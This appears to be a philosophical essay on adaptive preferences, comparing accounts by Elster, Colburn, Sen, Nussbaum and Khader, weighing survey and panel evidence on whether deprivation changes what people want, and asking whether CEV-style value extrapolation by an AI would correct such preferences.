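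Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for yourself what is valuable and living by that decision. You decide for yourself when you would endorse your values on reflection and nothing prevents that reflection from being your own. Covert influence is one thing that prevents this. Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain your preference only while you are unaware of it. For example, a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. If they found out about the trick, they would either disown the desire or find another reason for it, so the trick alone would no longer explain what they wanted.

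Similarly, the fox believes that the grapes are sour, but his only reason is that he cannot reach them, and he could not keep believing it if he knew that. If he had said "I can't reach those, so I'll learn to like blackberries", he would have had nothing to hide from himself. Colburn would count that as character planning, which can even support autonomy.

Colburn's distinction is clearer than Elster's, and it explains why someone who values autonomy should be concerned about the fox's preference. But it leaves out many people one might expect an account of adaptive preferences to include. A woman may know that she stopped wanting an education because no school would take her, and say so openly. Nothing about her preference is covert, so Colburn's argument gives no reason to distrust it, although her options were as poor as those of a woman who had deceived herself.

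### Vasanti and Jayamma

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum discusses adaptive preferences through the lives of women she met in India. One of them, Vasanti, lived in Ahmedabad with a husband who gambled, drank and became violent. When he ran out of household money for drink, he had a vasectomy to collect a cash payment from the local government, so she had no children to help her later. She stayed with him for years. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She wanted the violence to end and more control over her livelihood, but she did not think of herself as having rights that her husband was violating.

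Eventually she went back to her own family. She slept on the floor of her brothers' shop and sewed eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops, using a machine that had belonged to her father. Her brothers lent her the money for another machine. She disliked depending on them, so she borrowed from a bank run by the Self-Employed Women's Association and paid them back. When Nussbaum met her, she was earning 500 rupees a month, had two savings accounts and spent much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum later retold the story in *What Makes Life Good?*, published in The Nation, and added that women who leave such marriages often have nowhere to live and no way to earn money except by selling sex. Vasanti may therefore have stayed for years as much because of her limited options as because of her preferences.

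Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum, in southern India, for about 45 years. She moved 500 to 700 a day, twenty at a time on a plank on her head, and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men did this work at first, then moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter and paid up to twice as much. Employers never considered women for those jobs or let them learn the skills. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on tobacco, drink and meals out, while she supported the children and did all the housework. Nussbaum writes that Jayamma did not complain or protest, and seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her.

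By her mid-sixties, Jayamma could no longer carry bricks. The village office refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, even though they would not support her. Her daughters were more willing to help, but they had few skills because she had spent less on raising them than on raising her sons. She would not work as a servant because her community thought it shameful and she thought it meant siding with an enemy class.

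Jayamma is a less clear example in Nussbaum's introduction to the same book, where she "feels she has a bad deal" but sees no way of changing it. So she probably still wants a better one, even if she has stopped asking. Nussbaum also places her among women who later came to value things they had undervalued, but the introduction's account of her life includes no such change.

Women in a village in Andhra Pradesh are a stronger example. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum reports that they were happy with the improvements and would not choose to go back. Harriet Baber, in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), argues that philosophers who use adaptive preferences to explain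 such women's lives rely on a questionable idea of what a preference is.

### Deprivation, entitlement and flourishing

Sen was thinking of people who had been poor or subordinate for so long that they would suffer constantly if they kept wanting everything they lacked. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) he described how beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives take pleasure in small mercies because they have to go on living. He did not claim that they had deceived themselves. Adapting may be their most sensible option, but anyone who measures their lives by their contentment will miss how deprived they are.

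Nussbaum points out that Sen's range of cases is wider than Elster's in one respect, because it includes women who never wanted certain things, rather than wanting them and then giving up the desire. They learned from childhood that those things were not for them. Sen's range is narrower in another respect, because all the people in his examples lack something basic.

Nussbaum objects to Elster that adjusting to reality is often good for people. A child who wants to fly like a bird eventually drops the wish and is probably better off without it. Nussbaum herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. People don't give up such wishes as part of a plan, and they aren't free to fulfil them, so the resulting preferences look adaptive by Elster's criteria. A defender of Elster could reply that the child has only learned a fact about people and may still think that flying would be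 wonderful. That may be true of the child, but it doesn't cover a short man who stops caring about basketball because no team will ever choose him. Much like the fox, he has stopped wanting something he can't get, and he seems no worse off.

Elster was more concerned with people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum agrees that something was wrong there, but she thinks Elster cannot explain why it was worse than giving up basketball unless he adds an account of what people are entitled to. Her list of capabilities is meant to provide one. She also says that people leave an adaptive preference behind in two steps. They come to see that their situation is bad, and then that they have a right to a better one. Vasanti had always known that her marriage was bad, so she needed only the second step, while the women in Andhra Pradesh needed both.

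Nussbaum never gives an exact definition, however. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, works one out from her examples. Broadly, a preference is adaptive if it reflects a failure to recognize the value of something on Nussbaum's list. The examples suggest a narrower definition, in which the failure must also result from unjust deprivation. Terlazzo argues that this account is still perfectionist, although Nussbaum rejected perfectionism in her later work.

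In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that do not help people to flourish, and if we believe that the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and living in better conditions. Khader does not require the preference to be irrational or unconscious. A girl who leaves school at twelve because her family needs her wages may have an adaptive preference even if she can explain her reasons well.

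The last condition makes calling a preference adaptive partly a prediction, which events can count against. Suppose the girl's family later becomes comfortable and a good school opens next door. If she visits it, thinks the matter over and still does not want to go, there is less reason to call her original preference adaptive. Few of the other accounts can be checked in this way. But the condition depends on what observers believe about her, and they may be wrong for a long time before anyone improves her circumstances.

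### Five cases

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. The table covers the fox, the child, Jayamma, a footballer who can no longer run after an injury and takes up chess, and a monk who gave up a salary and a house to live in poverty. For this comparison, the fox counts as a person, and Jayamma, as Nussbaum's chapter describes her, has no sense that anyone is wronging her.

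| Is the preference adaptive? | Elster | Colburn | Sen | Nussbaum | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fox, who goes off grapes | Yes | Yes | Only if he needs the food | Only if he needs the food | Only if he needs the food |
| The child, who gives up flying | Yes, as Nussbaum reads him | Usually not | No | No | No |
| Jayamma, who accepts lower pay | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
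| The footballer, who takes up chess | Depends how it happened | Depends how it happened | No | No | No |
| The monk, who chose poverty | Not at first | No | No | No | No |

Elster and Colburn object to the way the fox changed his mind, however much he needed the grapes. For Sen, Nussbaum and Khader, how much he needed them is crucial. If the grapes were a treat, he has lost very little. But Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (2016) opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which the fox is nearly dying of hunger. That fox, like a starving man who persuades himself that he does not want food, has given up something everyone needs.

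The child gives up the wish to fly without planning to, so Nussbaum thinks Elster has to count the case as an adaptive preference. Colburn can usually exclude it, because a child can say "people can't fly, so I stopped thinking about it" without having to hide anything. The other three accounts exclude it because flying is not something people need or have a right to.

Jayamma is the hardest case for the process accounts. Elster would have to know whether she ever began to want better pay before her lack of prospects suppressed the wish, and after 45 years she might not know herself. Colburn would ask whether the explanation for her acceptance was hidden from her. Nussbaum writes that Jayamma knew how things were and expected them to stay that way, which seems like an explanation she could have given openly. Sen, Nussbaum and Khader can point to the unequal pay and the promotions closed to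 her, but they still need to know that she accepted these things. If she felt that she had a bad deal, as the introduction says, she had adapted her behaviour and perhaps her hopes, but not her preference.

The footballer might have decided to look for a game he could play sitting down, which would be character planning. He might have tried chess at a friend's suggestion and loved it, which would be learning. Or he might have concluded in hospital that football had always been a stupid game. Elster would call only this last change adaptive, and he would become more suspicious if the man stopped loving chess the week his leg healed. Sen, Nussbaum and Khader would see nothing wrong with wanting to play chess, however the desire arose, but they could still hold that society owes him treatment for his leg. Many disabled people would add that their contentment is not a sign of adaptation.

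Elster does not object to the monk's preference at first, because the monk shaped his wants deliberately. But Elster also warns that when people restrict their own options, the restriction may later sustain the preference that led to it. After thirty years in the monastery, the monk may love poverty partly because he has nowhere else to go. For Nussbaum, he still differs from a man born into the same poverty, because her list, as Terlazzo stresses, contains opportunities that people may decline. The monk gave up a house he could have kept, and the other man never had that choice, even if he says just as sincerely that he wants no more than he has.

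So the content accounts also depend on more than what a person now wants. The monk and the poor man want the same thing, and we can tell them apart only by finding out what options each had. Khader's definition includes the conditions in which someone formed the preference. An AI extrapolating people's values therefore could not identify the adaptive preferences from even an exact description of what people now want. It would also need to know how they came to want those things and what else they could have chosen, and on a content account it would need a standard for judging what they had gone without.

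### Bruckner's defence and Dorsey's doubt

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks most of this suspicion is misplaced. He holds that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, even though they arose in response to limited options. Which ones are worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal. If the footballer considers how he came to love chess and is glad that he did, he has good reason to keep playing, but if he feels that he is only consoling himself, he may have reason to look for something else.

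Bruckner is surely right about chess and about most of the small adjustments people make. His test also has the advantage that nobody else has to decide what is good for the footballer. It is less reliable when the standards people use to appraise their preferences have adapted as well. Friedman's obedient wife would condemn her dislike of the dishes and approve of her wish to obey. For Jayamma, the result depends on which of Nussbaum's descriptions is right. If she felt that she had a bad deal, her own appraisal already counts against her pay. If she saw nothing wrong with her pay, Bruckner's test gives no reason to discount her acceptance of it.

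Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) argues that adaptive preferences matter less to theories of the good than philosophers have thought. If we should discount Jayamma's acceptance of low pay, it may be because she did not know that other arrangements were possible, because she would reject it on reflection, or because low pay is bad for her whatever she thinks. These reasons can apply equally to preferences that are not adaptive. A rich man with every option open to him may want to smoke, and we might discount his craving for any of the same reasons. The fact that people adapt is therefore not enough reason to give up the view that a person's good consists in what they want.

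The five cases largely support Dorsey's view. All five people formed or changed a preference in response to their options, or may have done so, yet no account treats them all alike. The verdicts depend on self-deception, choice, need or entitlement. But when we have little other evidence, it is useful to know that a preference may be adaptive. If a worker with low wages and no other employer nearby says she is content, we have a reason to find out whether she knows what the same work pays elsewhere before we conclude that she is paid enough.

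## How strong is the evidence that deprivation changes what people want?

Most of the evidence about adaptation comes from surveys that asked people how healthy or satisfied they were, not what they wanted. A badly paid worker who says she is content may have stopped wanting better pay, but her answer could have other explanations. We need to consider those explanations before using the surveys as evidence that deprivation changes what people want.

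### Four ways to reach the same answer

Suppose Leela has had a bad knee for ten years. She rated her health at 4 out of 10 when the problem began and rates it at 8 now, although a doctor would find the knee no better.

Her feelings may have changed, so that the pain no longer upsets her. Or the knee may upset her as much as ever, but she may be using the scale differently, comparing herself with neighbours who cannot walk at all and giving an 8 to mean "good for someone my age". Her beliefs may have changed, so that she thinks nobody can treat a knee like hers and no longer considers it an illness. Or her wants may have changed, so that she no longer cares about walking to the market.

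Several of these may be true at once, but they would lead her to respond differently if a surgeon offered her a free operation. If she only uses the scale differently, she will accept at once. If she thought knees could not be treated, she will probably accept once the surgeon convinces her otherwise. If she has lost all interest in walking, she may refuse even though she believes the surgeon. If only her feelings have changed, she may be cheerful and still want the operation. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, saw nothing puzzling in a person who values something, lacks it and has learned to be happy without it.

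Sen's own descriptions of deprived people mix these possibilities. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) suggested that they may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, without hope of a better life, or willing to accept the existing order as legitimate. But in the 1985 lectures he said that people who do not desire what they cannot afford may value it as much as anyone else and lack only the hope of getting it. If so, many wants that seem to have disappeared would return once people thought they had a chance of satisfying them.

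### The widows of Singur

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Widowers reported poor health far more often than widows did. Sen later cited this as a sign that deprived women had stopped regarding their poor condition as ill health, since widows in rural India were often poor and shunned, and were unlikely to be so much healthier than widowers.

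The striking gap in the answers has several possible explanations. The widows may have been younger than the widowers. Someone else in the household may have answered for them. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) raises this problem about Indian health surveys in general. Or the widows may have understood the question differently. Sen mentions observers who found that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would either not understand the question or describe how her family was doing. A widow who answered about her family might still have felt ill and wanted treatment.

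Sen had better evidence that Indian women were deprived, whatever they said about themselves. In his 1985 lectures he pointed out that they died at higher rates than men in most age groups and used medical services less, and that rural girls showed more signs of undernourishment than boys in the same villages. But women's death rates were not higher after age thirty-five, and many widows are older than that. The figures also come from decades after the Singur survey. They make it plausible that the widows underrated their illnesses, but they do not prove it. A doctor would have to examine the widows and widowers and compare the findings with their answers. Even then, we would not know whether the widows had stopped wanting better health.

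### Kerala and Bihar

Sen made a similar argument about Indian states in the British Medical Journal in 2002. Kerala had the highest levels of literacy and the longest lives in India, but its people also reported the most illness. Bihar had short lives and very poor schools and clinics, yet its people reported some of the lowest rates of illness. People in the United States reported the same illnesses at even higher rates than Keralans. Sen argued that education and medical care help people recognise that they are ill, and that someone in Bihar might regard a treatable condition as a natural part of life.

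The pattern appears in national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014. Srinivasan and colleagues found that across these years people in Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal, Punjab and Andhra reported more illness than the national average, while people in Bihar, Assam, Rajasthan and several other states reported less. Interviewers in the 1950s looked for visible signs of illness, such as spending at least a day in bed or being unable to carry on normal activities, but later surveys counted anyone who felt ill. The ranking of the states held despite this change, so a greater readiness to call minor complaints illnesses is unlikely to be the only reason Keralans report more.

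Some of the extra illness reported in Kerala may be real, because people who live longer have more years in which to develop chronic diseases. Dilip (2002), as summarised by Srinivasan and colleagues, found that the odds of illness in Kerala were about four times as high among people over sixty as among younger adults. The group with the highest spending was also 41 per cent more likely to report illness than the group with the lowest, and this second finding fits Sen's explanation better. Dilip suspected that easier access to health care had created some of the differences artificially.

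Other researchers tested whether poorer and less educated people report less illness. In *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) used three national surveys from between 1995 and 2004, with years of schooling as their main measure of social position. They found the opposite of what Sen's argument seemed to predict. People with no formal education were about 2.5 times as likely as those educated beyond secondary school to report being sick in the previous 15 days, and 50 per cent more likely to report it for the previous year. Srinivasan and colleagues also found, using the 2014 survey, that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

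These results and Sen's comparison of Kerala with Bihar can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. In the invented figures below, people recognise all their illnesses in a state with good clinics but only a quarter of them in a state with few clinics.

| Group | Actually ill | Report being ill |
|---|---|---|
| Good clinics, educated | 20% | 20% |
| Good clinics, uneducated | 30% | 30% |
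| Few clinics, educated | 40% | 10% |
| Few clinics, uneducated | 60% | 15% |

Within each state, uneducated people report more illness than educated people. But people in the state with few clinics have twice as much illness as people in the other state and report half as much.

Uneducated people can also report more illness than educated people and still miss much of their own. Suppose 20 per cent of educated people are ill and all of them know it, while 60 per cent of uneducated people are ill and only half of them know it. The reported rates are then 20 and 30 per cent, a gap of 10 points when the true gap is 40. Subramanian and colleagues give us good reason to reject the claim that deprivation usually makes sick people describe themselves as healthier than the well-off, but they do not show that deprived people report all their illnesses.

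Even if Sen is right about Bihar, his explanation concerns what people believe about illness, not what they want. A man who thinks that everyone his age coughs may still want very much to breathe easily. We also cannot tell from the surveys whether he feels less distress than a Keralan with the same cough or needs worse symptoms before he calls himself ill. *Does Self-Assessed Health Reflect the True Health State?* raises the same difficulty about people with long-standing illnesses, who may rate their health much better than people who have just developed the same illness.

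Researchers can detect different uses of the scale by asking everyone to rate the health of the same imaginary person, described in a short vignette. If people in Bihar give a man with a constant cough 8 out of 10 and people in Kerala give him 5, they are applying different standards, and researchers can adjust for this when comparing people's ratings of their own health. Prinja and colleagues, whom Srinivasan and colleagues cite, recommended vignettes for this purpose. But people in Bihar might also give the man an 8 because they think his cough is untreatable, so vignettes do not fully separate standards from beliefs.

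### Falling into poverty

A panel study interviews the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare what a person says before a misfortune, just after it and years later. They can't tell whether anyone has adapted from surveys that interview different people each time. Suppose Karl rates his life at 7 out of 10, then loses his job, falls into poverty and lowers his rating to 6. If he adapts completely, his rating will return to 7 after a few years, even though he is still poor.

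Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, tested whether people's life satisfaction recovers while they remain poor, using data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the deeper their poverty was, and hardly recovered while they remained poor. The researchers found no particular cause of becoming poor that explained why people failed to adapt.

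This is the strongest evidence against the view that people generally get used to poverty. If the poor had learned to take more pleasure in small things, or had started giving higher scores for the same feelings, their scores should have risen. Opposite changes could in principle have hidden these effects, but it would be a strange coincidence if they cancelled out in such a large group.

The result does not cover everyone Sen and Nussbaum had in mind. Karl remembers a better life and probably knows people who still have one. Someone born into a poor family in a poor village may never have wanted the things he now goes without. A panel study that follows adults from a better period into a worse one cannot show how she would have felt if she had grown up with more. Germany also has a welfare state, and poverty there rarely means the hunger and lack of clean water that Nussbaum described in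 Andhra Pradesh.

Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, used ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to compare how people with the same current income judged their finances, depending on whether their income had risen, fallen or stayed level over the previous one to nine years. She took account of changes in family size and disability, and of the groups people might compare themselves with.

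Suppose Alan, Bill and Colin each earn £1,500 a month. Alan has earned that for years, Bill used to earn £2,500, and Colin used to earn £800. If people always judged their income against what they used to earn, Bill would be the least satisfied and Colin the most. If they adapted fully to whatever they had, all three would be equally satisfied. Over the longer periods she studied, Burchardt found that, compared with men and women like Alan, those like Bill were less satisfied, but those like Colin were no more satisfied. She concluded that people adapt to rising incomes, but less so to falling ones.

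This supports part of the case against using satisfaction as a metric. Colin's income has nearly doubled, yet his satisfaction no longer reflects the gain, and Burchardt argues that judgements of inequality need an objective standard such as capabilities. But it is little evidence that hardship makes people easy to please. If Colin had learned to expect little after years on £800, he might be delighted with £1,500. His expectations either rose with his income or were never very low.

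The short-term results are harder to interpret. People whose income had fallen since the previous year were less satisfied than those whose income was steady, but surprisingly, people whose income had risen were less satisfied too. Burchardt took this to mean that income is a poor proxy for satisfaction. A promotion may bring longer hours, for example, or a family may earn more because it has new debts to pay.

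### Becoming disabled

People recover more of their well-being after becoming disabled. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) followed people over time and estimated that those who became disabled regained roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the mental well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was. They described these figures as illustrative and called for more research. If a woman's score fell from 6 to 4 when she became disabled, it would later rise to between 4.6 and 5. There may be people like Sen's man, who cannot move about but is as contented as anyone else, but on these estimates they are not typical.

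Oswald and Powdthavee, like Burchardt, used fixed effects, a method that in effect compares each person with their own average. This removes permanent differences in how people use a scale, such as Ann calling an ordinary day a 9 and Ben calling it a 6. But if Ann's scoring becomes more generous after years of disability, the method will count the change as an improvement in her well-being.

Even if the improvement is real, it need not mean that she wants less. She may be doing more than she could in the first year because she has learned to use a wheelchair well, moved to a flat with a lift or found work she enjoys. She may also have stopped grieving for her old life but still want a treatment that would let her walk. A partial recovery in well-being does not justify doubting disabled people's own accounts of their lives.

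It is not clear why people adapt more to disability than to poverty. A newly disabled person may often be able to rearrange her life around a stable condition, while every month a poor person gets another bill she can't pay. Whatever the reason, a single rate of adaptation for every kind of deprivation would be misleading.

### Raising aspirations in Ethiopia

An experiment can change what people believe is possible without changing their circumstances. In *The Future in Mind*, Bernard and colleagues (2014) invited randomly chosen people in rural Ethiopia to watch documentaries about people from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or small businesses without help from the government or charities. A second group watched an ordinary entertainment programme, and a third group only answered the survey.

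Six months later, aspirations had risen among the people invited to the documentaries, but not in the other two groups. The documentaries also led people to save more and spend more on their children's schooling. Because people were assigned to films at random, initial differences between the groups in wealth or ambition are unlikely to explain the result. And because people changed how they used their money, the films did more than teach them to give more ambitious answers.

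The experiment supports Sen's suggestion that poor people may lack hope rather than desire. The films brought no money and opened no new schools, so if parents spent more on schooling, they had probably underestimated what it could do for their children. But a film can also create a new desire. Researchers would have to ask a mother before the film what she would choose for her daughter if school were free and sure to lead to a job, to tell whether she had long wanted an education for her daughter and given up on it, or first wanted it after the film.

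### What the studies can tell apart

| Evidence | What it measured | What it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Singur, 1944 | Health, in people's own words | None of the four changes |
| Indian states | Illness, as people reported it | None, though schooling and clinics suggest that beliefs matter |
| Clark and colleagues, Germany | The same people's satisfaction with life | Little sign of a changed feeling or use of the scale; no test of beliefs or wants |
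| Burchardt, Britain | The same people's views of their finances | Lasting differences in how people use the scale, but not changes in it |
| Oswald and Powdthavee | The same people's mental well-being | Lasting differences in how people use the scale, but not changes in it |
| Bernard and colleagues, Ethiopia | Aspirations and spending after a film | A changed belief from a changed use of the scale, but not a revived want from a new one |

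None of these studies estimates how many people have adaptive preferences, under any definition. Adults who become poor in a rich country seem to adapt only slightly, while people who become disabled adapt substantially but not completely. In places with few schools and clinics, deprivation may well lead people to under-report illness, though not so much that the least educated report the least. The evidence that deprivation removes wants altogether is much weaker, and consists largely of life stories like those Nussbaum collected. The women she describes in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water after a government programme, but they too may have learned what was possible before they wanted anything new.

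The evidence that deprivation changes what people want is weaker than many discussions of adaptation assume. David Clark, in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, observes that development ethics now widely accepts the idea that poor people suppress their wants and hopes. He adds that, if true, this is also a problem for the capability approach, whose supporters often use the idea to argue against utility. A researcher who asks villagers which capabilities matter to them also has to rely on answers that adaptation may have shaped.

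### Learning from distorted answers

An AI that learned people's values from what they say would repeat any distortions in their answers. If it divided a health budget between Kerala and Bihar by taking reports of illness at face value, it would send more money to Kerala, where people report more illness but live longer. If people in Bihar had a higher bar for calling themselves ill, the AI could use vignettes to correct their answers. If they did not know that their conditions were treatable, the corrected answers would still understate how much they could gain from treatment. And if some of them had stopped wanting to be well, the AI might predict all their answers without detecting that they had lost that desire.

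Learning from what people do would avoid the problem of the answer scale, because deciding whether to visit a clinic doesn't involve choosing a number. But people don't go to a clinic if they think it cannot help them or if there is none nearby. Sen thought that choices share many of the faults of desires, because choices partly reflect desires. Choices also reflect other motives. A mother may give her share of the food to her children because she cares about them, even if she is just as hungry as they are.

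Sen made an exception for choices, which are not biased against deprived people in the way that comparisons of desire are, because choices alone give no way of comparing one person's gain with another's. Leela's decision to take the bus shows that she prefers it to walking, but not whether she needs it more than her neighbour does. An AI that had to decide between them would need another measure, which could bring the bias back. If it used the price each was willing to pay, for instance, it would favour whoever had more money.

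Assuming from the start that deprived people have adapted would also be a mistake. The poor people in the German study reported that their lives had become worse, and they kept reporting it. An AI that marked down their satisfaction on the assumption that poor people overstate it would count their hardship twice. It would also misjudge a disabled man who is happy because he has found work he loves, if it treated his happiness as a sign that he had adapted to deprivation.

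Ratings from a million people like Leela would give a very precise average but would not show why they chose 8. An AI would learn more by asking them separately how much the knee hurts, whether they think a doctor could treat it, and whether they would want to walk to the market if they could. It would learn even more by following up with them after a clinic opened.

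## Would more knowledge and reflection correct an adaptive preference?

An AI that followed CEV would look beyond what people say about their lives and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. A defender of CEV could therefore treat adaptive preferences as one more kind of mistake that the extrapolation would remove.

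To test this, imagine a woman called Sunita who loads tiles at a factory for 300 rupees a day. The men there sort the tiles, which is lighter work, and earn 500. Like Jayamma, who carried bricks on similar terms, Sunita does not complain, and when asked, she says her pay is all right.

Her acceptance could rest on an adapted belief, if she thinks no factory would ever pay a woman 500 rupees. It could rest on an adapted want, if she knows some factories would but after twenty years no longer cares about more money or easier work. Or it could rest on an adapted standard of what is right or what she deserves, if she thinks men ought to earn more. Many real people probably combine these, but knowledge and reflection affect each kind of adaptation differently.

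### Knowing more

If Sunita's only problem is a false belief, she is in the same position as Fred with his two boxes. The AI works out that if she knew a factory ten kilometres away pays women 500 rupees for sorting, she would want to work there.

But her belief may be true. If no factory in the district lets women sort, Sunita already knows her options, and more information about them will change nothing. The economist Gary Becker argued, in a lecture that Nussbaum cites, that such situations can sustain themselves. When employers and teachers think members of a group are less productive, the group gets less education and training and so becomes less productive. The AI therefore has to ask both what Sunita would choose from the jobs that exist and what she would choose if sorting were open to her, and the phrase "knew more" doesn't specify which question matters.

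An adapted want is harder to correct, because Sunita already knows what sorters earn. But she may not have imagined their lives vividly. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano even though he knows that giving it to a malaria charity would save several lives. The paper supposes that he would give the money away if he pictured those lives more clearly. Similarly, Sunita may know that sorters go home less tired without ever having pictured an evening when her back does not hurt. Picturing one might bring the want back or leave her as indifferent as before.

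If she thinks that men ought to earn more, she could learn every wage in India and still think so.

### Thinking faster

More thought helps when Sunita's views conflict. Suppose she would be furious if the factory paid her daughter 300 rupees for the heavier job. After a week's reflection, she might notice that she has no reason to accept for herself what she would reject for her daughter.

But low aspirations can be consistent. Suppose Sunita compares three arrangements, two at a time, in which women earn less than men, the same as men, or more. If she always prefers one of the pair, she can answer in eight ways. Two are circular, like the tastes of the diner in Arbital's example, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The other six are consistent rankings, and two of them put lower pay for women first. Consistency alone gives Sunita no reason to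 give up either of those two. If she has also taught her daughter to expect less, more reflection might only make her better at defending her view.

In Arbital's version of CEV, people would also have considered all the arguments. One argument for equal pay starts from the principle that people who do equally useful work deserve the same reward. The argument would move Sunita if she accepts the principle for men and has never thought of applying it to women. If she rejects the principle, the argument gives her no reason to accept its conclusion.

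### Becoming the person she wishes to be

On some paydays Sunita feels a flash of anger when she sees the men counting their money. She is ashamed of this because she believes a good woman is patient, and she hopes to become more patient as she gets older.

Sunita's case now closely resembles that of Fred, who hoped to be free of the hatred behind his plan to kill Steve. If an AI reduced Sunita's anger as Yudkowsky reduced Fred's hatred, it would be applying the condition correctly, but it would remove the only remaining sign that she wants better pay. We welcome the result in Fred's case but not in Sunita's because we think killing Steve would be wrong and her anger is justified, and neither of these judgements comes from the procedure.

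CEV also lets people decide which of their desires to include, and that could make this worse. If the AI asks Sunita as she is today, she will tell it to leave out the anger.

The order in which the AI applies the conditions could matter too. If Sunita first learns how much her employer saves by having patient workers, she may stop admiring patience and stay angry. If she first becomes as patient as she wishes to be, she may learn the same facts calmly and want nothing to change. An AI could also trace where her ideal came from, much as Yudkowsky imagines looking through the history of Fred's mind. That might persuade her to drop it, but people often keep ideals they know they got from their parents.

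The philosopher Connie Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person she should be. The person's ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by counting ideals among a person's motives. CEV goes further by giving ideals a separate condition. This helps when people's ideals are better than their impulses, but it also gives Sunita's ideal of patience priority over her objection to her pay.

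### Growing up with whom?

CEV extrapolates people together partly because Yudkowsky wanted to include the social influences that make people nicer. He also thought the extrapolation might exclude influences not worth including, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

How Sunita developed would depend on the people around her. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who made videos with the Self-Employed Women's Association. Datania said that when poor women saw others like themselves working in health care, they gained the confidence to learn such work. Among these women, Sunita would probably come to want equal pay, but among her husband's relatives and the factory's foremen, she might become more certain that she should not have it.

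Videos can also teach women to stay hidden at home all day, and Nussbaum points out that we would not call that progress. She thinks we regard Datania's videos as a correction because we already value self-respect and economic independence, and she doubts that any purely formal test could distinguish the two kinds of video.

A defender of CEV could reply that nobody would have to choose Sunita's company, because the extrapolation includes everyone alive. But the AI would still have to predict whom she would listen to, and people often listen most to those who already have authority over them. The other people in the extrapolation may also have adapted, including those who benefit from the present arrangement. Nussbaum gives the example of a 1913 story by Rabindranath Tagore, in which a young man loves and respects his educated wife, but his family mistreats her until she falls ill. He knows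 he could save her by taking her away, but when his father shouts at him he does nothing, and she dies.

The husband understands the facts and knows he is a coward. Nussbaum rejects the comforting idea that he has a better, truer self beneath his habits. If she is right, more time among men like him might not lead anyone to speak up for Sunita.

### Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton

CEV shares these difficulties with older full-information accounts. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated, careful reflection on the available information, without pressure, rewards or praise from anyone else. In 1982, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of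 mind best suited to rational choice.

The philosopher Peter Railton added another step. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines a person, A, and a version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, use an example to explain why the difference matters. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him already knows, so he has no desire to look. Likewise, a fully informed Sunita would not need to ask around about wages, but she might want the real Sunita to do so.

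Harsanyi and Brandt both wanted to improve people's preferences without bringing in outside values, and Nussbaum argues that neither succeeded. Jayamma had long thought of unequal control over household income as women's lot, and Nussbaum asks whether someone who thinks this way is in a state of mind conducive to rational choice. If Harsanyi says yes, his method may leave her preference unchanged. If he says no, because rational choice requires a sense of one's own worth and freedom from fear and traditional hierarchy, he has brought in outside values.

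Harsanyi also refused to count antisocial preferences such as envy, resentment and malice, even when they were fully informed. To apply that rule to Sunita, someone would have to decide whether her anger on payday is envy of the men or a fair complaint, and they could not tell which from her preferences alone.

Brandt thought his therapy would remove aversions that people picked up from their culture without real experience, such as an aversion to collecting rubbish or to marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum replies that people also learn from their culture to hate cruelty and to care about justice. A therapy that removed everything Sunita had learned in this way might end her belief that men deserve more, but it could also remove any belief that she deserves the same. Brandt also expected therapy to weaken desires that early poverty had exaggerated, as in a wealthy man who still eats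 stale bread to save for his old age. But calling that desire exaggerated requires some idea of how much saving is sensible, just as saying that Sunita wants too little requires some idea of how much she should want.

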